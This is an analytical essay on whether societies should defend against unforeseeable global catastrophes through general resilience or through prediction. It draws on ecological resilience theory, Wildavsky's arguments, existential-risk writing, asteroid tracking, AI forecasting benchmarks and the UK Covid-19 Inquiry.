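# Resilience versus prediction as strategies against unforeseeable catastrophes

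## What makes a catastrophe unforeseeable, and the two ways to defend against it

Societies can protect themselves against worldwide catastrophes by identifying a particular danger in advance and acting against it, or by building up their capacity to live through catastrophes in general. A telescope survey is an example of the first approach. If it finds an asteroid on a path that crosses the Earth's, astronomers can work out the orbit and engineers have time to try to deflect it. The survey provides no protection if it misses the asteroid or if the next disaster is a volcanic eruption. A food reserve, an example of the second approach, feeds people after the harvest fails, whether dust from an impact, ash from an eruption or smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

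An *anticipatory defence* is a measure that works only if someone identified the specific hazard in advance. *General resilience* is the capacity to survive, adapt to and recover from harm whatever its cause. The term comes from research on ecosystems and the societies that depend on them. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the capacity to absorb shocks of all kinds, "including novel and unforeseen ones". The paper distinguishes it from *specified* resilience, the ability of one part of a system to withstand one kind of disturbance. Its example is Australian farmland, where managers try to keep the water table below the level at which salt ruins the soil. Specified resilience of this sort is an anticipatory defence, because someone had to understand the danger from salt first.

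Resilience and prediction describe types of measure rather than types of hazard, and one hazard can call for both. Helm, of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, points out in *Managing Extraordinary Risks* that conventional risk management requires prior knowledge that a risk exists. Helm considers generic resilience especially good value against the countless rare risks that planners cannot foresee individually, and gives a meteorite as an example of a threat too rare to justify its own programme. This is sensible advice if the meteorite might destroy a few roofs in a city, but not if an object ten kilometres across threatens the planet, because no emergency service could handle the impact.

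General resilience is harder to define. Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that favour it: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (levels of government that can each act at their own scale), monitoring, leadership and trust. Some of these conflict. Modularity keeps damage inside one compartment, as firebreaks do in a forest, while openness lets a stricken region draw on its neighbours but also lets a banking collapse spread from country to country. Carpenter and colleagues offer no formula for the balance, and they concede that the breadth of general resilience makes it difficult to name specific steps for creating it. Resilience is also hard to measure. A survey team can count the asteroids it has found, but Yu, Rao and colleagues (2016), in *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, note that an accurate measurement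 of resilience is often possible only after a system has failed and begun to recover, which would be too late if the failure were the end of civilisation.

### Robustness, redundancy and response

Official definitions of "resilience" tend to combine several related ideas. The United Nations definition, in the *Resilience* entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers withstanding a hazard, absorbing the damage, adapting to the hazard and recovering afterwards. Both a seawall and a town that rebuilds after a flood fit this definition, so anyone choosing between these two approaches needs separate terms for them.

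The seawall provides robustness, which Yu and colleagues define as resistance to a particular set of disturbances whose frequency and intensity analysts have anticipated. Robustness therefore protects only against what analysts anticipated. Carpenter and colleagues recount that before the Japanese tsunami of 2011, engineers had built seawalls for a maximum wave of 5.7 metres, but the tsunami wave was 14 metres high.

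Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes a brittle system as one whose performance collapses when a surprise pushes it beyond the range it can normally handle. Woods calls the opposite "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when this happens. A hospital emergency department does this after a mass-casualty event, when staff bring in new resources and change their priorities. Woods distinguishes this ability from both building things stronger and bouncing back afterwards. General resilience, as defined above, includes the stretching and the later recovery, but not the added strength. Public policy has a similar division. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* (Li, Taeihagh and colleagues, 2020) reports that robustness-oriented climate policies seek stability within a specified range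 of uncertainty, while resilience-oriented ones try to improve a system's ability to adapt, partly through learning by doing.

Redundancy means having more units than normal operation needs, such as a second pump or a duplicate seed bank. It can serve either strategy, but it helps only to the extent that the spares do not share a weakness. The Japanese nuclear plants had backup diesel generators, but planners had placed them on the assumption that the seawalls would hold. To avoid shared weaknesses, Carpenter and colleagues value "response diversity", meaning components that do the same job but react differently to a disturbance.

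Response is action that stops a harmful event from growing. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, places it between prevention and resilience in three layers of defence. The paper's resilience layer is narrower than general resilience because it applies only once a catastrophe is global. A response can be an anticipatory defence, such as a stockpiled smallpox vaccine, or a source of general resilience, such as a hospital ward that can isolate a patient with any infection.

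### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

How much a defender can rely on anticipation depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, extends this distinction into a grid with one axis for knowledge of probabilities and another for knowledge of outcomes.

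| | Outcomes well characterised | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Airline safety is mostly a matter of risk, because long records show how often aircraft crash and what happens when they do. Nuclear war is closer to uncertainty, because analysts can describe a range of outcomes but have no series of past cases to derive a single agreed probability from. Ambiguity arises when people disagree about the outcomes themselves, such as which harms to count, where to draw the boundaries, or how to weigh one loss against another. It can persist even after the event, when the event's probability is no longer in question. Li and colleagues' summary of Stirling's scheme misses this difference because it defines ambiguity and uncertainty in effectively the same way.

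Ignorance is the condition in which "we don't know what we don't know". Stirling's examples include the thinning of the ozone layer, endocrine-disrupting chemicals (substances that interfere with hormones) and BSE, or "mad cow disease". The mechanisms were unexpected, so nobody had the parameters to calculate the risks at all. Conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, but under ignorance neither is known.

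Stirling offers the grid as a heuristic rather than a taxonomy, and says the four conditions typically occur together. With climate change, for example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide is well understood, but the probability of the most extreme warming is not, and people disagree about how to value the damage.

### Four grades of unforeseeability

Strictly, an *unforeseeable hazard* is one whose mechanism the defender cannot describe or model before the hazard occurs. People use "unforeseeable" much more loosely, for anything that took them by surprise. It helps to grade hazards by what the defender knows about them.

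| Grade | What the defender knows | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard, unknown timing | The mechanism and its usual effects | The date and size of the next event | A great earthquake |
| Known class, unknown member | How hazards of this type behave | The particular one that will strike | A new virus |
| Known vulnerability, unknown cause | Which system would fail, and what would follow | What will make it fail | A long loss of sunlight or electricity |
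| Wholly unknown mechanism | Nothing specific | The cause, the path and the kind of damage | Ozone depletion before chemists suspected it |

Anticipatory defences become less effective further down the table, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky starts from this point to argue that ignorance favours resilience. But the decline is gradual. Someone who knows only the class of catastrophe can still prepare for it, for instance by building factories that can switch quickly from one vaccine to another.

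The 2011 tsunami belongs in the top row because Japan's planners knew about tsunamis but underestimated how large one could be. Carpenter and colleagues explain why such errors are easy to make. Earthquake magnitudes, flood damages and wildfire sizes have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme events are far more likely than under a bell curve, so past records are a misleading guide to the next record.

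Medieval Venice is the best historical example of defending against a threat whose general type is known but whose specific identity is not. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) recounts that the Venetians did not know that a bacterium caused plague. They did know that something was spreading the disease, and that was enough for them to quarantine incoming ships.

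Defenders can prepare for a loss of sunlight without knowing what will cause it. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by the critical system they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and how prevention and mitigation fail. This classification groups together an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war, because each can cut the sunlight that reaches the ground and so starve people far from the original event. Ways of producing food through a "winter" of several years would help against all three. They should also help against a cause of darkness that nobody has thought of, although this is an inference from the classification and not a finding of the paper. Avin and colleagues caution that usefulness against several risks does not by itself make a measure a priority, because probability, effectiveness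 and cost also matter.

The same example shows a limit of defence "whatever the cause". Anyone who builds a food reserve is predicting that people will be alive and hungry, and the reserve would not protect them from a hazard that killed in another way. General resilience therefore requires some foresight, though much less than deflecting an asteroid does.

Most hazards called unforeseeable seem to fall in the two middle grades, where the defender knows the class or the vulnerability. Baum argues that a threat is completely unknown only if there is no information about it, and that this is rare. Even BSE, which Carpenter and colleagues cite as an event outside the scope of experience, was a new member of a known family of brain diseases. Its route through animal feed surprised people, so it falls between a known class and an unknown mechanism. Ozone depletion is a better candidate for the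 bottom row, since the chemicals responsible had seemed inert and benign.

This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and nobody has made a count. The cases are also a biased sample, because they are all disasters that somebody survived and later explained, and none came close to killing most of humanity. Partial knowledge of a threat also doesn't settle which strategy to prefer. Baum's other examples are a superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials far more powerful than humans, both of which people can at least imagine in advance. Baum thinks resilience could do little against either, and that reducing the probability of the threat may be a better use of resources.

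### Unforeseeable to whom, and when

Whether a catastrophe is foreseeable depends on who is trying to foresee it and when. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the risks that people create partly by whether those people know they could do harm. An *unseen* risk is one that a small group sets off unknowingly, most plausibly while developing an unprecedented technology. A *latent* risk comes from something that very many people do without knowing the danger, and it usually stays hidden because the damage is indirect or delayed. Asbestos was in wide use before its users learned that it caused disease, and societies burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this contributed to climate change. In both cases the physical mechanism stayed the same and only people's knowledge of it changed.

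Knowledge of a hazard also varies between people at the same date. Writing in *Nature* in 2010, Stirling noted that dissenters gave the first warnings of both ozone depletion and BSE, at a time when official assessments did not list either as a possible risk. The difference in knowledge is even greater with deliberate attacks, since the designer of a new pathogen would understand a hazard that its victims could not describe.

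A defender can reduce some of this ignorance by looking harder. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular horizon scanning, and organisations designed so that warnings reach decision-makers. Avin and colleagues suggest working through neglected combinations of critical systems and spread mechanisms in the hope of finding dangers nobody has described, though they accept that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. It is also hard to know which dissenters to listen to, because the warnings about ozone and cattle feed that in hindsight deserved attention arrived among others that came to nothing.

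### Global and existential catastrophe

A *global catastrophe* is an event that does severe damage worldwide. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed half of all people would be a global catastrophe, and it would become an existential one only if the survivors also died out or could never rebuild. Extinction is the clearest case, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that other outcomes would also permanently curtail humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might be one. People disagree about which futures would count as a permanent loss, which is an example of Stirling's ambiguity.

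A defence against extinction can succeed even if most people die. A food reserve that fed one person in a thousand would fail terribly as famine relief, but it might be enough to keep the species going. Defenders can learn from a disaster that leaves survivors, as a city does when it builds a better wall after a flood, but extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

How often a global catastrophe would become an existential one depends largely on whether survivors could rebuild, and there is little evidence on that. Egypt's Old Kingdom collapsed about 4,200 years ago from causes including a succession struggle and a catastrophic failure of the Nile, and Egypt later reunited under new kings. But Baum (2018) stresses in *Resilience to global catastrophe* that a collapse of modern global civilisation would be unprecedented. No earlier society had tightly connected worldwide networks,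 advanced science and technology, or a population of billions, and it is unclear whether these would make recovery easier or harder.

An aligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly every field and reliably pursues what is good for them. If asked to protect humanity, it would foresee many hazards that no human institution can, and might therefore put nearly all its effort into defending against the hazards it predicts. If it failed to predict even one hazard that could do permanent damage, humanity's survival would depend on how much general resilience the AI had kept in place.

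## The argument that ignorance favours resilience, and the objection from extinction

If nobody can tell what the next catastrophe will be, it seems sensible to spend less on forecasts and more on the ability to cope. The best-known case for doing so comes from Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies should handle the risks of new technology. It builds on ideas that ecologists and political scientists developed during the 1970s. In outline, the argument runs:

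1. People can imagine an unlimited number of dangers, but they have limited resources to spend on defences.
2. Most of the dangers they predict never arrive, and some that do arrive are ones nobody predicted.
3. Money and effort committed to one forecast are hard to move when a different danger turns up.
4. People should therefore keep most of their resources general, deal with dangers as they appear, and learn from the damage.

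The conclusion also depends on how well each kind of defence works. Suppose a government can spend its budget either on defences against a list of predicted hazards or on a general reserve. The specific defences prevent a fraction *a* of the harm if the hazard that strikes is on the list, and none of it otherwise. The reserve prevents a smaller fraction *b* whichever hazard strikes. If *q* is the probability that the hazard is on the list, the specific defences do better on average when *q* × *a* is greater than *b*. With *a* at 90% and *b* at 30%, *q* must be greater than one in three. Wildavsky's premises are reasons to think *q* is low, but they do not establish the size of *b*, which may be very small for the worst catastrophes.

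### Why the list of dangers never ends

Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, describe a choice between two errors. A society can err by omission, letting an avoidable disaster overwhelm it, or by exhaustion, using up its resources on evils that might never happen in order to stop the few that would. The evils that do appear are limited, at least by people's capacity to recognise them, whereas "the nightmares that might occur are potentially limitless".

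Looking harder for dangers can make the list of them longer. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compares the risk assessment of the time to the European witch hunts. An inquisitor asked whether the accused was a witch, and no observation could have shown that she was not. Clark thinks the question "Is this a risk?" has the same defect. If rats survive the largest dose of a chemical that can be mixed into their food and water, researchers can force-feed them more, or try mice or rabbits. The search has no "stopping rule", so it ends only when researchers find harm or run out of money.

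The comparison is harsh on toxicologists, and Clark grants that real risks exist. Clark's history also suggests a way to shorten the list of dangers. In 1610 the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frías reviewed the witch burnings at Logroño in Spain and found no actual witchcraft. Salazar banned torture and ordered the Spanish Inquisition to ignore accusations without independent evidence, and the number of trials fell steeply. Planners could likewise defend only against dangers for which there is some evidence. But that standard would exclude unforeseeable hazards as well as imaginary ones, because nobody has evidence of the unforeseeable ones in advance.

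### What ecologists meant by resilience

The idea that a system can be ready for events nobody has predicted owes much to the ecologist C. S. Holling. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) separates two properties that earlier ecologists had treated as one. *Stability* is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster and fluctuates less. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb change and still persist.

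A system can be very resilient but not very stable. When Holling wrote, the spruce budworm, an insect that eats conifers, had broken out six times in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s, and was very rare between outbreaks. An outbreak needs both mature stands of fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills most of the mature fir but spares much of the spruce and all of the birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back. Holling argues that these wild fluctuations keep all the forest's species going.

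Holling pictures a population as a point moving inside a bowl that has a slice cut out of one side. The bottom is the equilibrium, and the population goes extinct if a swing carries the point out through the gap. Stability depends on the slopes around the bottom, while resilience depends on the size of the safe region and the height of the gap's lowest edge above the bottom. A manager who measures only how steady a population is could therefore miss a change that brings the gap closer. Holling warns that fishing for the largest steady catch might cause such a change, leaving a stock that looks healthy until a chance event destroys it.

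Clark describes how managers tried to hold the budworm forest steady in the 1950s by spraying insecticide to stop an outbreak. The spraying preserved the mature trees, and so preserved the conditions that had caused the outbreak. By 1980 the insects had spread throughout New Brunswick, and only continuous, expensive spraying prevented an epidemic. Clark reports a similar history for American rivers. Levees and dams controlled the ordinary floods, people settled on the newly protected land, and exceptional floods then did more damage than ever before.

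Clark recommends "soft-fail" design, which means choosing measures whose failure will be tolerable, since ignorance guarantees that some of them will fail. Farmers do this when they plant a mixture of crop strains, accepting a lower yield in normal years so that a new disease won't destroy the whole harvest. Holling reaches much the same position by a different route, arguing that managers should keep options open and assume that future events will be unexpected, an approach that "does not require a precise capacity to predict the future". According to Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, resilience has since become a prominent idea in fields from public health preparedness to the protection of critical infrastructure, and Holling's paper is the source.

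### When Wildavsky would anticipate

Wildavsky turned these ideas into advice for governments. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, lists the general resources a society should accumulate: organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. People can use these to solve problems they did not foresee. Resilience in this sense needs less prediction than anticipation does, but much more growth.

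Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience only under strict conditions, which the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* in the 1988 book lists as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". A tracked asteroid on a collision course could meet them. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky would anticipate only when people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. If only one of these holds, Wildavsky still leans towards resilience, since a badly aimed preventive measure may do more harm than good.

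This preference rests on what Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, that the safety of a whole depends on its parts taking risks. Competitive markets work this way when some firms fail and the economy adapts. The budworm forest also works this way, because outbreaks kill mature firs but the forest persists.

Wildavsky relies heavily on the fact that people in rich societies, which take many technological risks, live longer and have fewer accidents than people in poor ones. Katzman, in a 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, accepts this on average but doubts that every further gain in wealth brings more safety, pointing out that relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada. Short calls Wildavsky's examples strong but selective, and questions whether trial and error deserves all the credit Wildavsky gives it for improving safety. Scientific study and public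 health monitoring revealed many hazards, so some of the improvement may be due to anticipation.

The case for general resources still seems fairly strong for ordinary dangers, because money, knowledge and competent organisations help with nearly all of them. But all of this evidence comes from harms that left most people alive. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident refuted the case for taking risks. Whatever the merits of that reply, engineers could learn from the accident.

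### Extinction allows no second trial

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) treats the worst risks as different in kind. He distinguishes between *endurable* risks, from which people can recover, and *terminal* ones, which kill or permanently cripple everyone they affect. People learned to manage risk by trial and error, from dangers such as wild animals, epidemics, earthquakes and wars. These struck many times, and each time survivors could prepare better for the next one. Extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, so any defence has to be in place beforehand.

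Bostrom cites the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was impossible. If it had been possible, they could not have discovered it by experiment and then corrected the error. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice also fails here, because the whole that is supposed to benefit would be lost along with its parts.

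Defenders of resilience can answer that people don't need to have learned from a disaster to survive it. Wildavsky advises keeping resources general and learning from errors, and extinction rules out only the second. A refuge could save a remnant of humanity from a disaster that had never happened before. Bostrom's own list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct includes "something unforeseen", against which nobody can prepare a specific defence. He tentatively ranks it as more probable than natural disease or an asteroid impact.

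This answer is partly sound, but the refuge remains untested. Wildavsky holds that organisms and organisations can hardly become resilient without experiencing adversity, and Holling's evidence supports this. Thirty years of Canadian records showed that forest insect populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but could absorb extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier but coped worse with a freak season. Populations seem to be resilient to the range of shocks they have already been through. A shock big enough to threaten all of humanity would be outside the range modern civilisation has experienced.

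Smaller disasters might supply some of the missing experience. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to develop a mouse contraceptive and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident harmed only mice, but scientists learned from it that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. If that is right, most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could learn from them.

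But small disasters teach little about large ones when there is a threshold between them. In Holling's account, a system behaves regularly inside its safe region and changes suddenly once it crosses the threshold. Fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years before the populations collapsed, and the fish did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased. Each good year would have made the next seem safe. Short makes a related criticism of Wildavsky, arguing that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a point beyond which recovery is impossible.

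Wildavsky had partly conceded the point a decade before the book. He and Weiner accepted that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This leaves far fewer hazards to anticipate, since most disasters are recoverable. It also conflicts with the 1988 rule, which makes anticipation depend on how much people know. If a hazard is both irrecoverable and poorly understood, as all unforeseeable existential hazards are, the earlier test favours anticipation and the later one favours resilience.

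The concession can also expand to cover almost anything. Bostrom thinks nuclear war counts as an existential risk as long as "we can't be sure" it would not exterminate humankind. Many technologies would meet that standard, which brings back the danger of exhaustion. Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against serious threats before the science is certain, to Pascal's wager, and complain that the principle's supporters ignore the harm prevention can do. Ignorance alone does not settle how much weight to give a tiny or unknown chance of extinction, which is a question for formal decision rules.

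### Three cases, and a threat about which nothing is known

Baum doubts that ignorance favours either approach. Risk analysis focuses on reducing the probability and size of losses, while resilience analysis focuses on maintaining or restoring a system's critical functions. Baum finds the two comparably suitable for threats that are unknown, hard to quantify, systemic, or improbable but catastrophic. Some information is nearly always available, and both methods can use it. Both risk and resilience analysts have overlooked systemic threats and unlikely catastrophes, but Baum attributes this to poor practice rather than to the methods.

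Venice during the plague is Baum's example of success. The Venetians had no modern epidemiology, but they could roughly gauge the threat from how many people were dying. Baum counts their quarantine of incoming ships as both risk management and resilience management. By the stricter definitions used here, the quarantine was an anticipatory defence against a known class of hazard, and it would not have helped with a failed harvest. The case also fits Wildavsky's account of learning from harm, since the city survived to improve its methods.

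Baum's other two cases, a superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity, are hypothetical. Baum judges AI the more probable threat because people are actively working on it, so even very uncertain dangers can be roughly compared. If resilience could do little against either one, as Baum thinks, then *b* in the earlier formula is close to zero, and a specific defence is worth having even if *q* is low. One likely reason resilience would do little is that an intelligent opponent could target the food reserves that would help people survive a dust cloud.

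People have already named both of these threats, so they reveal little about the ones nobody has thought of. Baum concludes that risk analysis and resilience analysis are both impossible for a threat about which there is no information. He is right about the analysis, but a store of grain feeds people whether or not anyone analysed the cause of the famine. Without the analysis, though, the defender cannot work out how large the store should be, or whether people will need food or something else.

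A small crater lake in Italy, which Holling describes from another researcher's study of its sediments, shows that resilience can last for many centuries without any foresight and still fail. The lake's biological productivity stayed at the same low level while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland and then to forest. In about 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water. The lake had absorbed much larger changes, but this one seems to have been enough to transform it.

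## What prediction has achieved and where it has failed

Prediction involves four tasks: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it strikes, working out when it will strike next, and knowing what would stop it. People can succeed at some of these and fail at others. Seismologists know which faults produce great earthquakes and roughly how often, but they cannot predict the date of the next one. Engineers can still strengthen buildings, because this helps whenever the earthquake comes. Wildavsky wanted nearly all of this knowledge before choosing anticipation over resilience, but many useful defences require only part of it.

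### Asteroids

Astronomers have made good progress on all four tasks with asteroids. At the start of December 2026 they knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, according to the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Newsletter December 2026*. ESA keeps 2,221 objects on a risk list because it cannot yet rule out an impact, although the probability is usually very low.

The share of large asteroids found matters more than the total number found. More than a decade ago astronomers passed the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, but they have probably found fewer than half of those above 140 metres. In October, NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the rest (NASA, 2026).

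*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates of how often several natural disasters occur. Asteroids at least one kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres across about once in 6 million. Volcanologists agree less about how often eruptions eject 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. One estimate is once in 1.1 million years, and another is once in 17,000 years, about 65 times as often.

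The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how the estimated chance of a collision can change as measurements improve. It is about 60 metres across and was briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Astronomers soon ruled out a collision with the Earth, but a 4.3% chance remained that it would hit the Moon on 22 December 2032. They calculate this chance from the range of places where the asteroid might be on that day, given the errors in their measurements. New observations shrink the range, so the chance tends to rise while the Moon is still inside it and falls almost to zero once the Moon is outside it.

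In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 twice with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that this reduced the uncertainty about the 2032 encounter by a factor of more than 30. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface, and attributes the revised forecast to more precise knowledge of the orbit rather than a change in it. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the same team ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

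This precision depends on a few instruments. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* describes how radar measurements in 2021 reduced the uncertainty in the predicted position of another asteroid, Apophis, at its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and helped rule out a collision in 2068. On 31 July 2020 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to rule out seven possible impacts by a different asteroid, but a cable failure shut the telescope down in August.

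NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The crash shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026. Scientists had thought the crash might have left an enormous crater, changed the asteroid's shape or made no visible difference. Hera's first images show some of each, with a stadium-sized crater across the full width of one face and other areas apparently untouched.

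Neither asteroid threatened the Earth, and success with Dimorphos does not mean engineers could deflect the largest objects. An asteroid ten kilometres across would have nearly 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if it were equally dense, so deflecting it would take a far stronger push, a very long warning, or both. Asteroids are also unusually easy to predict, because gravity determines their paths almost completely and they do not adapt to defences.

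### AI forecasters and events without precedent

Weather is harder to predict than an orbit because small errors in the starting measurements grow, but forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather every day. AI models trained on decades of weather records now match or beat physics-based models on many measures of accuracy for forecasts several days ahead. Nobody has a comparable record of global catastrophes to train a model on.

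AI systems have also become good at forecasting politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In an earlier round of results, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best AI models, equal to about a year of AI progress. By July 2026 several AI systems had statistically caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

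Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It points out that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, because one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

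A competition with fresh human forecasts supports the institute. In it, the forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged about −20, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in summer 2026, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as evidence that humans lead by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

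These results are very weak evidence of how well forecasters can predict events with no precedent. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All were about events due by the end of May. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that its market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment objects that those questions include one about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

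Metaculus also prompts its own bots with a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for a competition about the next few months, but it could lead a bot to discount early signs of something new.

Even in a competition about catastrophes, good forecasters would be hard to tell from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance this year, and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If it doesn't happen, their scores under the Metaculus formula differ by only 0.1 points, which is less than the difference Wilson could not distinguish from chance.

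The larger problem is that the competition's questions can cover only hazards that somebody has already identified, so it tests only the later tasks. Epstein makes a similar criticism of formal risk assessments at industrial plants in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, because they omit any accident that nobody imagined. AI may be good at identifying new hazards, but researchers would need a different test to find out. They could, for example, train a model only on texts from before 1970 and see whether it would flag some apparently harmless chemicals as a possible threat to the ozone layer.

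### Britain prepares for influenza

The United Kingdom expected and planned for a pandemic, but still had to improvise when Covid-19 arrived. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Baroness Hallett (2024) traces much of the failure to how officials described the danger. The government's 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and made half the population ill. In the other, a new disease other than influenza killed 200 people and made 2,000 ill.

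Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. In 2013 the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had described an outbreak on that scale as likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The scenario still used the committee's figures, and planners acted as if only influenza could cause a pandemic.

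This affected what officials thought they could do about an outbreak. They assumed that contact tracing would stop small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but that almost nothing would stop influenza. Under the national strategy of 2011, they planned for an influenza pandemic in which half the population had symptoms and 2.5% of those died, or 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Hallett concludes that when people called the country well prepared, they meant that it could manage this many deaths, not prevent them. Neither plan suited Covid-19, which spread like influenza but required contact tracing on a scale nobody had prepared for.

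Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that failing to plan for stopping a pandemic was a bigger error than expecting the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had a reason to blame the thinking behind it. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, partly agreed, but thought it sensible to also have a plan for when everything else fails.

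The government virtually abandoned the strategy in 2020, although some of the preparation was still useful. Advice to wash hands, stay at home when ill and limit close contact applies to many respiratory viruses, and officials used a draft influenza bill as the basis for emergency legislation. The government's ability to borrow may have helped most, since its spending on Covid-19 will probably exceed £376 billion. George Osborne, the finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that there is "no point having a contingency plan you can't pay for". Osborne was defending his budgets, and Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic. Still, the money helped against a disease for which there was no plan, as Wildavsky's argument for general resources would suggest.

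Preparations that assumed the virus would be influenza, or that it would spread regardless of efforts to stop it, were much less useful. Influenza antivirals do not work against a coronavirus. Planners had no testing and contact tracing system they could scale up, and no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown. The Treasury had never planned for the whole population being asked to stay at home for months.

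Several witnesses and government departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. Hallett rejects this because two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. By the grades set out earlier, Covid-19 was an unknown member of a known class. Hindsight makes the omission look more obvious than it was, but the advisory committee's warning was available years in advance.

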